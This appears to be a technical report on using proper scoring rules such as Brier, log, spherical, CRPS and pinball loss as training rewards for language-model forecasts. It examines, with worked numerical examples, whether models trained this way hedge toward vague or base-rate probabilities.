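# Proper scoring rules as training rewards for language-model forecasts, and whether the trained models still hedge

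## What is a probabilistic forecast, and what does it mean to hedge one?

A probabilistic forecast gives the chances of the possible outcomes of an uncertain event, whereas an ordinary prediction names only the outcome the forecaster expects. Meteorologists developed much of the theory of grading such forecasts. Their main tool is the scoring rule, a function that gives a forecast a numerical score once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Since 2025, researchers have used proper scoring rules as rewards to train language models to forecast events and quantities. A model trained this way might still play safe by favouring vague distributions, or it might become overconfident. To find out which, we need to define what a forecast contains and what it means to hedge one.

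The simplest forecast is a single probability for a yes-or-no event. When there are several possible outcomes, the forecaster gives each a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of course notes by Zhang and Ding, uses the example of tomorrow's weather: 20% rain, 30% snow, 50% neither. To forecast a number, such as tomorrow's wind speed, the forecaster can give quantiles, which are values that the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. If the 10% quantile is 4 metres per second and the 90% quantile is 12, the forecast gives a 10% chance of a speed below 4 and a 10% chance of one above 12. A full distribution, written F(x), gives the probability that the outcome will fall below x for every possible value x.

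Ziegel (2025) points out in *Proper scoring rules* that a single best guess does not quantify uncertainty. It also hides differences in skill. Zhang and Ding imagine two people who bet at even odds on events that each happen 60% of the time. One knows that the chance is 60%, and the other thinks every event is certain. Both bet yes every time, so no number of bets will show which of them is the better forecaster.

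A language model can give a distribution by writing probabilities or quantiles in a single response (a stated distribution). A researcher can also sample many single-number answers to the same question and treat their spread as the forecast (a sampled distribution).

This report uses several terms from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by grading its attempts. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the texts it could write. A rollout is one sampled response to a question, usually some reasoning followed by a forecast. The reward is the number that the grader, here a scoring rule, assigns to the rollout. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, and training makes rollouts with positive advantage more likely. Suppose four rollouts put an event at 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the event happens, and the reward is minus the squared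 error. The rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, with a mean of about −0.13. If that mean is the baseline, training makes the 70% and 90% responses more likely. If the event had not happened, training would have made the 50% and 60% responses more likely instead. A single question therefore always pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and these pushes balance only over many questions.

### Calibration, sharpness and resolution

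Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharp probabilities for yes-or-no events lie near 0 or 1, and sharp forecasts of a number have narrow intervals. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. A forecaster can therefore produce sharp forecasts simply by being overconfident.

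Resolution is how far the forecasts separate cases with different outcome frequencies, whether or not the stated probabilities are right. A forecaster who writes 20% where 80% is correct and 80% where 20% is correct has terrible calibration but excellent resolution, because a reader who knew the numbers were swapped could swap them back.

The usual summary of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the forecasts into K bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability p_k and the observed frequency f_k, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the N forecasts:

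ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |f_k − p_k|

where n_k is the number of forecasts in bin k. The result depends on how one draws the bins, and over- and underestimates within one bin can cancel. ECE also has no term for resolution, so a forecaster can bring it to zero without knowing anything about individual questions.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. As a loss, lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes as

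Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (n_k / N) · (f_k − p_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N) · (f_k − f)²
- uncertainty = f · (1 − f)

Here k runs over the distinct probabilities that the forecaster used, and f is the overall frequency of the event. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower values are better. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition from the Brier score to proper scores in general.

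Take ten yes-or-no questions, five of which come true. For five of the ten the available evidence points towards yes, and four of these come true. For the other five it points towards no, and one comes true. Four forecasters answer all ten:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base-rate | 50% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
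| Informed | 80% on five, 20% on five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Timid | 60% on five, 40% on five | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Bold | 95% on five, 5% on five | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

The base-rate forecaster gives every question the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of the event. She put ten events at 50% and five happened, so her calibration is perfect and her ECE is zero. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. The timid forecaster's are far more useful, despite having the worst ECE of the four, 0.20.

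Siegert's derivation shows that the reliability term is exactly how much the Brier score would improve if each stated probability were replaced by the observed frequency of the events given that probability. For the timid forecaster, changing 60% to 80% and 40% to 20% lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16. Such relabelling cannot help the base-rate forecaster, who gives every event the same probability. Zhu and Ebert, in a note for weather forecasters, say that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

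### Four things people call hedging

Meteorologists use "hedging" in a narrow sense that goes back to a 1967 note by Murphy and Edward Epstein. Wilson and Ebert quote the definition: "Hedging is said to occur whenever a forecaster’s judgment and forecast differ". In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson write q for the forecaster's belief and p for the reported probability, so the forecaster hedges if p differs from q in either direction. Wilson and Ebert's example is a forecaster who believes 50% and reports 20%, which is more definite than the belief. Jolliffe and Stephenson describe a score, the average absolute error, under which forecasters always do best on average by reporting 0 or 1, unless they believe exactly 50%. Moving a forecast to 0 or 1 for this reason is also hedging in the meteorologists' sense, although most people would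 call it overstating one's confidence.

Whether such misreporting is wrong depends on who designed the score. In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe compares two remarks from Murphy and Epstein's paper. One is that a meteorologist should not hedge, and the other is that a meteorologist evaluated by a particular scoring system can be expected to hedge to get the best possible score. The remarks can both hold if misreporting cannot improve the score, which is why propriety matters.

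Wilson and Ebert also use "hedging" for something honest, when a forecaster with little information spreads probability over many outcomes and avoids the extremes. A wide distribution is correct for someone who knows little. Such forecasts often do better on the Brier score than confident ones, and Wilson and Ebert attribute this to the forecaster's freedom to report a true belief, not to any trick.

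In ordinary speech, people hedge mostly through wording such as "may", "could" or "cannot be ruled out". Wilson and Ebert cite the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "To avoid a definite decision or commitment". A scoring rule cannot grade this kind of hedge, because "it could rain" fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% one. Jolliffe reports Murphy's 1978 argument that the wish to eliminate hedging should encourage forecasters to speak in probabilities. A language model's response can contain both verbal hedges and a probability, such as three paragraphs of caveats followed by a forecast of 95%. If the reward depends only on the number, the caveats don't affect it.

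Finally, hedging can mean what it means to a gambler, which is betting on the other side to limit a possible loss. A wheat grower might bet on drought even if he thinks it unlikely, because the winnings would offset a failed crop. Similarly, a forecaster who dreads one very bad score can report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a report of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a report of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who believes 80% and reports it expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 50% instead worsens the expected score by 0.09 but removes the risk of scoring 0.64.

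### A definition that works for language models

Murphy and Epstein's definition of hedging compares a forecast with the forecaster's judgement. We can learn a human forecaster's judgement by asking her in private or watching what she bets on. A language model's judgement could be the probability it states at the end of one response, the average of those probabilities over many rollouts, the probability the network gives to "yes" as the next word, or some quantity that researchers decode from its internal activations. These can differ, and it isn't obvious which should count as the model's belief.

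Training makes it harder to tell whether a model is hedging. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) presents the standard theory, in which a rational agent already holds a belief and picks the report with the lowest expected penalty. Reinforcement learning changes the network that produces both the reasoning and the reported probability. If a model gave 80% before training and gives 65% afterwards, its estimate may have changed, or it may be reporting a number that differs from its estimate. The output alone does not show which.

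Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes consistency, which is how well forecasts match the forecaster's judgement, from quality, which is how well they match what happened. Only quality can be measured from forecasts and outcomes, so this report bases its working definition of hedging on quality. A forecast is hedged if it is vaguer, or nearer the base rate, than the information behind it warrants. An honest wide forecast from thin evidence is therefore not hedged. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, likewise judge how sharp a forecast should be "on the basis of the available information set".

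Hedging in this sense only partly overlaps with underconfidence. An underconfident forecaster, like the timid one, states probabilities less extreme than the observed frequencies support, and so is miscalibrated. But if the base-rate forecaster had the same evidence as the others and ignored it, she hedged more than any of them, even though she was perfectly calibrated.

### How to test for it

The quickest check for hedging is a histogram of the stated probabilities. If many forecasts are close to 50% or the base rate, they lack sharpness, but you also need the outcomes to tell whether the forecaster is hedging or ignorant.

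The usual measure of ranking ability is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. The informed, timid and bold forecasters all score 0.8, because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and squeezing them all towards the middle doesn't change that order. A high AUC together with a histogram of forecasts bunched in the middle is therefore reason to suspect hedging.

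The Brier skill score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of the base-rate forecast. The base-rate forecaster scores 0, the informed one 0.36, the timid one 0.20 and the bold one 0.27. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the skill score is no longer strictly proper if the base rate is computed from the questions being scored, because the reference then depends on the outcomes. Murphy found that the resulting incentive to hedge is modest when a score of this kind is computed over a whole collection of forecasts, and almost none for collections of 100 or more. A weak reference can also inflate the skill score. Siegert scored forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009 with a measure of error in degrees, and obtained 0.138 for the forecasts, 0.22 for the long-run climate and 0.18 for a simple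 projection from the previous year. The forecasts' skill is therefore 0.37 against the climate but 0.23 against the projection.

The most direct test of hedging is to move all the forecasts away from 50% and see whether the score improves. A common way to do this is to multiply the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by a factor greater than one. With a factor of two, the timid forecaster's 60% becomes 69% and the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.17. The informed forecaster's 80% becomes 94%, and the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18. Halving the log-odds instead helps the bold forecaster, whose 95% becomes 81% and whose score improves from 0.18 to 0.16.

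When the base rate is far from 50%, a correction for hedging has to push forecasts away from the base rate. Suppose 5% of events happen and a forecaster whose evidence supports 30% hedges to 10%. Doubling the log-odds of 10% gives about 1%, which is even further from 30%. One should instead take the difference between the log-odds of the forecast and those of the base rate, and multiply it by a factor greater than 1. One should also fit that factor on one set of questions and test the correction on another, since testing it on the same outcomes would overstate how well it works.

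Ten questions are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to tell the timid forecaster from the informed one. With five events that each have a true chance of 80%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. With a hundred events per group, the standard error falls to 4 points.

All of these tests rely on information that remains in the forecasts. If a model answered 50% to every question, its zero skill would show that the forecasts were useless, but not whether the model was hedging or had no useful information. Establishing that it hedged would require another way to obtain the same information, such as a different prompt, a set of sampled answers, or another forecaster with the same evidence.

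### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues say the aim of forecasting is to maximise the sharpness of the forecasts subject to calibration. They proposed this principle because the standard check on numerical forecasts had passed bad forecasters. That check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(x), which is the value of the forecast's distribution function at the outcome. If the forecasts are right, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A hump in the middle of their histogram suggests that the forecasts are too wide, and a U shape often means that they are too narrow.

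In each round of their simulation, a number μ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the true distribution. The climatological forecaster, the counterpart of the base-rate forecaster, ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The "unfocused" forecaster sees μ but mixes a randomly shifted distribution into the forecast. "Hamill's forecaster", named after the meteorologist who devised it, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students, each with a different bias. Over 10,000 rounds, all four produced essentially flat PIT histograms.

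| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval | CRPS (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Coverage barely differs among the four forecasters, but interval width ranks them, as does the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for numerical forecasts that depends on both calibration and sharpness. The climatological forecaster's intervals are about 40% wider than necessary, which a coverage check would not reveal.

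Real forecasts can be too wide in only one part of the distribution. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm site on the Oregon-Washington border. The 90% intervals from a standard time-series method contained 90.4% of the outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%, so the middle of the distribution was somewhat too wide.

"Calibrated" has several meanings for forecasts of a number, and none of the usual ones is strict enough alone to guarantee the principle. Gneiting and colleagues prove that if a forecaster issues the same distribution every time and the PIT values are even, the variance of that distribution cannot be smaller than the average variance of the true distributions. For forecasts that vary from case to case, they construct a counterexample with two forecasts, one too wide and the other too narrow. The errors cancel in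 the histogram, so the PIT values are perfectly even overall, although the forecasts have a smaller total variance than the true distributions. They conjecture that the principle holds if forecasts must be calibrated within many subsets of the cases as well as overall. A flat histogram over a language model's whole test set could therefore conceal hedging on one kind of question and overconfidence on another.

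## Why does a proper scoring rule reward honest probabilities?

A forecaster who knows the scoring rule can work out which reported probability gives her the best expected score. Under a proper rule, it is the probability she believes. Under some natural-looking rules that are not proper, she does better by exaggerating or hedging.

As before, let q be the forecaster's belief and p the probability she reports. Write L(p, 1) for her loss if the event happens and L(p, 0) for her loss if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

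L(p; q) = q · L(p, 1) + (1 − q) · L(p, 0)

The rule is proper if L(q; q) ≤ L(p; q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. With m possible outcomes, p and q become lists of m probabilities, and the expected loss is Σ q_i · L(p, i). For a reward, where higher is better, the inequality reverses. The algebra is the same whether q is a belief or the actual chance of the event.

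Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their probabilities. John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

### The Brier, log and spherical scores

Three strictly proper scores come up repeatedly. If outcome i occurs, they are:

- Brier loss = Σ (p_j − o_j)², where o_j is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others
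- log loss = −ln p_i
- spherical reward = p_i / √(Σ p_j²)

On a yes-or-no question, the Brier sum counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no". The previous section's form, (p − y)² with y equal to 1 or 0, is half that sum, and all the yes-or-no figures below use it too.

The log loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that every proper rule with this property is a version of the log score. The difference between the log score and other proper rules matters when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives snow 50% and it snows. Her log loss is 0.69 however she divided the other 50%. Her Brier loss is 0.375 if she split it evenly between rain and dry weather, and 0.5 if she put it all on rain. The Brier score still rewards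 honesty on average. If she believed that snow and rain each had a 50% chance, the even split would have an expected loss of 0.625, against 0.5 for the honest report, because its loss is higher when it rains.

The log loss also has no upper limit. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens has an infinite loss, whereas the worst Brier loss on a yes-or-no question is 1.

### The proof for the Brier score

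On a yes-or-no question the expected Brier loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to the report is

−2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q)

This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at p = q and nowhere else. Expanding the squares gives the same result in a more useful form:

expected Brier loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

An honest forecaster expects a loss of q(1 − q), which no report can reduce. Misreporting adds (p − q)² to the expected loss.

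For the log loss, the derivative is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which has the same sign, so the same argument applies. The proof for the spherical score is geometric. Its expected value is the length of q times the cosine of the angle between p and q, treating both lists as vectors. The cosine is greatest when the vectors point the same way, and since each list sums to one, p and q must then be identical.

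Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, prove the stronger result that, for yes-or-no questions, the expected loss under any strictly proper rule keeps rising as the report moves further from the true probability in either direction. Even a small hedge therefore raises the expected loss, and a larger one raises it more.

### Scores that reward exaggeration, and one that rewards hedging

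Zhang and Ding discuss a simple rule that gives a forecaster who reports probability p a score of p points if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of snow expects 0.52 points if she reports 60% and 0.60 if she reports 100%. In general, if she believes the probability is q, her expected score is 1 − q + p(2q − 1). This is linear in p, so her best report is 100% whenever q is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. The absolute error |p − y|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, equals one minus this score, so minimizing it favors the same extreme reports.

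The absolute error can also reward incoherent forecasts. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) describes drawing one ball at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a forecaster who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3, while one who gives each colour 0 has a total error of only 1, even though one of the three colours must be drawn.

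The Brier score can be seen as a correction to the linear score. Written as a reward, it is 2p_i − Σ p_j² − 1, which is twice the linear score minus a penalty that grows as the forecast becomes more concentrated. Zhang and Ding point out that this penalty removes the linear score's incentive to push the report all the way to 0 or 1. The penalty is only large enough to cancel that incentive.

The exponent has to be exactly two. Buja and colleagues show that among losses of the form |p − y|^r, only r = 2 is proper. For r greater than 1, setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

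p / (1 − p) = (q / (1 − q))^(1/(r − 1))

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her loss is the absolute error raised to the power r. Her best report is about 94% when r = 1.5 and about 67% when r = 3. Cubing the error therefore rewards hedging, even though the cubed error, like the other losses, is lower for forecasts nearer the outcome. Taking the square root of the Brier loss on each question, before averaging, gives the absolute error again, which rewards exaggeration.

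A bare accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states a probability, and the grader counts it as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%, the reward is proper but not strictly proper. For an event with a 70% chance, reports of 51%, 70% and 99% all have an expected reward of 0.7, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages overconfidence.

If the model instead answers only "yes" or "no", the natural forecast is the share p of sampled answers that are "yes". The expected reward is then qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), the linear score again. If an event has a 70% chance, a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time is right 58% of the time, while one that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time. Accuracy rewards therefore push p to 0 or 1.

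### Why information pays and vagueness does not

Propriety has a geometric meaning that also explains how these rules treat vague forecasts. Let the reward S be minus the loss. For a fixed report p, the expected reward q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0) is a straight line in q. Under the Brier rule, the line for a report of 50% is flat at −0.25, and the line for a report of 80% rises from −0.64 at q = 0 to −0.04 at q = 1.

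Each possible report has its own line, and the height of the highest line at q, written G(q), is the best expected reward available to a forecaster whose belief is q. G is convex because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, meaning that a chord between any two points on the curve never lies below it. For the Brier rule, G(q) = −q(1 − q), a U-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. Under a proper rule, the line for the report q reaches the curve at q, so each report's line is a tangent.

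The construction also works in reverse. Start with any convex curve G, and let the forecaster's report choose a tangent. The heights of the tangent at the two ends are the rewards:

- S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p) · G′(p)
- S(p, 0) = G(p) − p · G′(p)

With G(p) = −p(1 − p), the reward is −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't, which is the Brier score. With G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), it is the log score. Leonard Savage published this characterisation in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gave a rigorous version and extended it to forecasts of any kind of outcome. Under mild conditions, every proper rule comes from a convex function in this way, and the rule is strictly proper exactly when the function has no straight stretches. On a straight stretch, several reports share one tangent and so earn the same reward.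 The curve for the accuracy reward is a V with two straight arms, so every report above 50% earns the same reward.

Because G is convex, evidence can never lower a forecaster's best expected reward. Suppose she knows only the base rate q̄, so her best expected reward is G(q̄). She then sees evidence that sorts the questions into groups whose chances average q̄. Her best expected reward is now the average of G over the groups, which by Jensen's inequality is at least G(q̄). If G is strictly convex, the evidence raises her best expected reward whenever the groups' chances differ.

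In the previous section's ten-question example, the informed forecaster's Brier score was 0.09 better than the base-rate forecaster's. This gain equals the variance of the chances across the groups, which is Murphy's resolution term. Under the log loss, the same evidence lowers the best expected loss from 0.693 to 0.500.

A proper rule rewards resolution and gives no bonus for vagueness. Under the Brier, log and spherical scores, an honest 50% has the worst expected score of any honest forecast on a yes-or-no question. A forecaster without evidence should still report the base rate, because a more extreme forecast would have a worse expected score. If the base rate is 50% and she guesses 80% or 20% at random on each question, her expected Brier loss is 0.34, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

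According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a documentation page for the software package scoringrules, proper rules "encourage honest predictions, and discourage hedging". This follows directly if hedging means reporting something other than one's belief. It also holds if hedging means, as it does in this report, giving a forecast vaguer than the available information warrants. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that, under a strictly proper rule, the forecast with the best expected score is the true distribution of the outcome given the available information. A base-rate forecast made despite good evidence is therefore not optimal. The theorem doesn't show that a forecaster or a training process will find the best forecast.

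The curve also explains why scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.09 on questions with a 90% chance and 0.24 on questions with a 60% chance. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing forecasters who answered different questions unless the comparison separates how predictable the questions were from how good the forecasts were.

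### A probability as a set of bets

A probability can also be seen as a list of bets that the forecaster would accept. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, on sale at price c. Someone who reports p commits herself to buying the ticket if c is below p and refusing it if c is above. She can go wrong in two ways:

- If she refuses the ticket and the event happens, she has missed a profit of 1 − c.
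- If she buys the ticket and the event doesn't happen, she has lost c.

Now suppose she faces such tickets at every price between 0 and 1, and let w(c) be the weight that the designer of the rule gives to the price c. Her total loss is

- L(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) · w(c) dc, over prices from p to 1
- L(p, 0) = ∫ c · w(c) dc, over prices from 0 to p

With equal weight at every price, the integrals are (1 − p)²/2 and p²/2, half the Brier loss. With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the log loss. Under general conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted mixture of this kind. This result is usually credited to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). The weight w(c) is the second derivative of the convex function G, so prices get more weight where G bends more sharply.

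This gives another explanation of why honesty pays. A misreport changes only the bets at prices between p and q. If the true chance is 70% and the forecaster reports 50%, she refuses tickets priced between 0.5 and 0.7, each of which is worth 0.7 on average. If she reports 90%, she buys tickets priced between 0.7 and 0.9 that are worth less than she pays. In both cases every changed bet is a bad one, so no set of weights could make the misreport profitable. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) derives the exact cost:

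extra expected loss = ∫ |q − c| · w(c) dc, over prices between p and q

If the weight is zero over a whole range of prices, misreporting within that range doesn't change the expected score. For example, if a designer puts all the weight on prices between 0.4 and 0.6, a forecaster who believes 90% can report 65% and expect the same score. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can therefore allow a good deal of hedging, although it never rewards it.

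Philosophers have used the betting interpretation to explain why anyone should insist on propriety. Absolute error seems like a good measure of accuracy if accuracy just means closeness to the truth, and Levinstein doubts that the idea of accuracy alone can rule it out. He starts instead from practical decisions. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet. If she judges her probability by the average loss from the decisions she might base on it, Schervish's theorem implies that she is using a proper rule. The weights then describe which decisions she expects to face. Those who want a purely epistemic measure of accuracy will not accept that starting point, and Levinstein notes that many of them regard one rule, usually Brier's, as correct for everyone. The practical view is more helpful for someone designing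 a reward, because it connects the choice of rule to how people will use the forecasts.

### Where on the scale errors cost most

The weights of a strictly proper rule matter when a forecaster makes errors. If she could report the true probability on every question, it would not matter which strictly proper rule she faced. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the table compares the expected losses from an honest report, a hedged report of 50% and an overconfident report of 90%. The spherical score is subtracted from one to make it a loss, and the absolute error is included for contrast.

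| Rule | Report 50% | Report 70% | Report 90% | Report 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Log | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite |
| Spherical | 0.293 | 0.238 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Absolute error | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.340 | 0.300 |

All three proper rules give the lowest expected loss at the honest report of 70%, while the expected absolute error keeps falling until the report reaches 100%. But the proper rules differ in how they penalize hedging and overconfidence. The Brier score penalizes reports of 50% and 90% equally. The log loss adds 0.082 to the honest forecaster's loss for the hedged report and 0.154 for the overconfident one, nearly twice as much. The spherical score penalizes the hedge more, adding 0.054 for it and 0.033 for the overconfident report.

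The weights account for these differences. The Brier weight is constant. The log weight is about 4.2 at a price of 0.6 and 6.3 at a price of 0.8, and it grows without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1. The spherical weight is largest at 0.5 and falls towards both ends. For small errors, Buja and colleagues approximate the penalty as ½ · w(q) · (p − q)², so the weight at the true probability determines the penalty for an error of a given size. Under the Brier score, reporting 50% for an event with a 54% chance incurs the same penalty as reporting 1% for an event with a 5% chance. Under the log loss, the penalty for the error near zero is about 13 times as large.

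Buja and colleagues put many of these rules into one family by giving the weight the shape of a beta distribution:

w(c) = c^(α − 1) · (1 − c)^(β − 1)

When α and β are equal, the rule treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically, and lower values put more weight on probabilities near 0% and 100%. The last column below shows the extra expected loss from reporting 90% divided by that from reporting 50%, when the true chance is 70%. Buja and colleagues derived boosting loss from boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers.

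| Rule | α = β | Weight, up to a constant | Cost of 90% relative to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosting loss | −1/2 | (c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 2.6 |
| Log | 0 | 1 / (c(1 − c)) | 1.9 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| No common name | 2 | c(1 − c) | 0.56 |

As α and β grow together, the weight concentrates around 50%, and in the limit the rule becomes the accuracy reward. Unequal values shift the weight to one side. With α = 1 and β = 3, for example, the weight is (1 − c)², and Buja and colleagues describe the rule as suited to decisions with a threshold of 25%. They also caution that when a rule weights both extremes heavily, a model too simple to fit the true probabilities everywhere may fit badly at both ends of the scale.

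Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the honest forecast has the highest expected reward, but the margin can be small. Shao and colleagues consider a question with 100 possible outcomes, where the true chance is 90.1% for one outcome and 0.1% for each of the others. They compare the honest forecast with an overconfident one that gives the likely outcome 100%. The expected rewards are 0.9011 for the honest forecast and 0.9010 for the overconfident one under the spherical score, and 0.8119 and 0.8020 under the Brier score, written as a reward with a maximum of 1. Under the log score they are −0.778 and minus infinity. A training process with noisy rewards could easily miss the small difference under the spherical score, whereas the log score gives an infinite penalty whenever an outcome forecast at 0% occurs.

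The choice of rule can decide whether a hedger or an overconfident forecaster scores better. In the ten-question example, the bold forecaster had a better Brier score than the timid one, but the timid forecaster had a better log loss, 0.59 against 0.64. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice between them has to depend on what the forecasts are for.

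## How do CRPS, pinball loss and the log score grade a forecast of a number?

Pinball loss and the CRPS depend on how far the forecast is from the outcome, while the log score depends only on the density the forecast gives to the outcome. All three are proper, but they differ in how heavily they penalise forecasts that are too wide or too narrow. Scores in this section are losses, so lower is better.

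### Pinball loss

Pinball loss applies to a single quantile. Suppose a forecaster reports r as the 90% quantile of tomorrow's wind speed. If the outcome is y and the level of the quantile is τ, here 0.9, her loss is

- τ · (y − r) if y is above r
- (1 − τ) · (r − y) if y is below r

Her loss is 0.9 for each metre per second the speed is above her report and 0.1 for each metre per second it is below. This gives her a reason to report a high speed, and the ratio of the two penalties determines how high.

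Let G be the true distribution, and suppose she raises r by a small amount d. With probability 1 − G(r) the outcome lies above r and her loss falls by τd. With probability G(r) it lies below and her loss rises by (1 − τ)d. The expected change is

(1 − τ) · G(r) · d − τ · (1 − G(r)) · d = (G(r) − τ) · d

As r increases, her expected loss falls while G(r) is less than τ and rises once G(r) is greater. Her best report is therefore the value where G(r) = τ, which is the true τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so it penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and the best report is the median.

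A forecast that gives several quantiles can be scored by averaging their pinball losses. Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, trained language models on this average over 200 quantile levels. The models read a product description and output quantiles of the product's price through an added numerical layer rather than as text.

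Gneiting and Raftery prove that the true quantile remains the best report if we apply any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to both r and y in the pinball loss.

### Three ways to write the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score grades a whole distribution F:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. Every threshold x poses a yes-or-no question, namely whether the outcome will be at most x. The forecast answers it with the probability F(x), and the integrand is the Brier loss on that answer. Because the Brier score is proper at each threshold, the CRPS is proper too. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. From formulas in Waghmare and Ziegel, the expected score when the true distribution is G is

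expected CRPS = ∫ G(x) · (1 − G(x)) dx + ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The first integral is the loss that even an honest forecaster expects, and the second is the extra loss expected from misreporting. The expected Brier loss on a single event splits the same way.

The CRPS also has a form that needs no integral over thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. On its own it would reward a forecaster for putting all the probability on the median. The second term gives her credit for spreading her forecast out, which might look like a bonus for vagueness, but the factor of one half makes the credit just large enough to cancel the first term's preference for a point.

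A normal distribution shows how delicate this balance is. Suppose the truth is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the forecaster reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the credit for spread is c · E|X − X′|. Her best report satisfies

s² = 2c² / (1 − 2c²)

With c = 0.5 this gives s = 1, the honest report. Her best report is s = 0.69 with c = 0.4 and s = 1.60 with c = 0.6. Once c reaches about 0.71, widening the forecast always lowers her expected loss.

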